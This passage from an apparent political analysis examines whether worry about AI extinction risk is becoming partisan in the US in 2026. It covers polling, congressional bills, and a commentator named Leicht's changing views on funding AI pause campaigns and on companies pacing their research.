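AI shares much of what made climate change a Democratic cause, including remedies that require regulation and an industry with money to fight them. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* notes that regulating technology companies sounds left-wing and beating China sounds right-wing. The partners in Irreplaceable's walkout were mostly progressive groups, which makes it easier for Republicans to see a freeze as a progressive cause.

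A reader told Transformer that a purely left-wing movement would not sway a right-wing government. As an example, the reader said many of Trump's own supporters had helped oppose a recent plan by Mike Lee, a Republican senator, to sell public land. The same people might respond to AI as a threat to their independence and livelihoods, but less readily if the warning came with left-wing demands. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a long-time campaigner on equality and emissions, describes a left-right split as almost inevitable and says it would mean "a lot of trouble".

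*As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier on Security, March 2026) suggested that the main division might instead be between populists and people who trust established institutions. The alliance of Sanders and Bannon and the 99 to 1 Senate vote both fit that description well.

By late 2026 the evidence of a partisan split was mixed. In YouGov's surveys, liberals had become 17 points more likely than conservatives to worry that technology might end the human race. That gap is much smaller than the 57-point gap between the parties over the priority of climate change in 2020, though the two questions measure different things. The votes against data centres would also have been difficult to win if only one party's supporters disliked the centres.

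Opposition to the AI industry still crosses party lines, but belief that AI could cause human extinction is starting to divide along them. Trump's claim that fears of an AI takeover are a hoax adds to this division, as does a bill whose main sponsors are two of the most left-wing members of Congress. If a Republican co-sponsored a ban on superintelligence, that would be good evidence that the division is not yet fixed.

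### Has anyone changed their mind?

Leicht had already softened his 2025 advice that donors keep their distance from movement-building before September. By July 2026 he expected employees of AI companies to become very rich when their companies went public, and wanted them to fund many competing organisations, with "an AI safety PAC in every backyard". He added that donors who wanted to support groups calling for a pause should do so. This extends his earlier case for many narrow groups, but it is much more tolerant of campaigners he had wanted funders to avoid.

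In the ChinaTalk interview, he doubted that catastrophic risk would become a major political issue, because a warning severe enough to alarm people would probably come too late. The events of September counted against this prediction, since Coxon's resignation alarmed a great many people without any catastrophe.

A week after that resignation, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) discussed how companies might pace their research. Leicht wanted companies to agree on what pacing means, let independent evaluators inspect their work, and get the government to remove legal barriers and bind any company that refused. He neither repeated nor withdrew his objection to a mass movement in the article. But his opponents had little reason to abandon their movement, because the experts' plan needed both Trump and Congress, and Leicht thought Trump was uninterested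 and Congress was unlikely to act in time.
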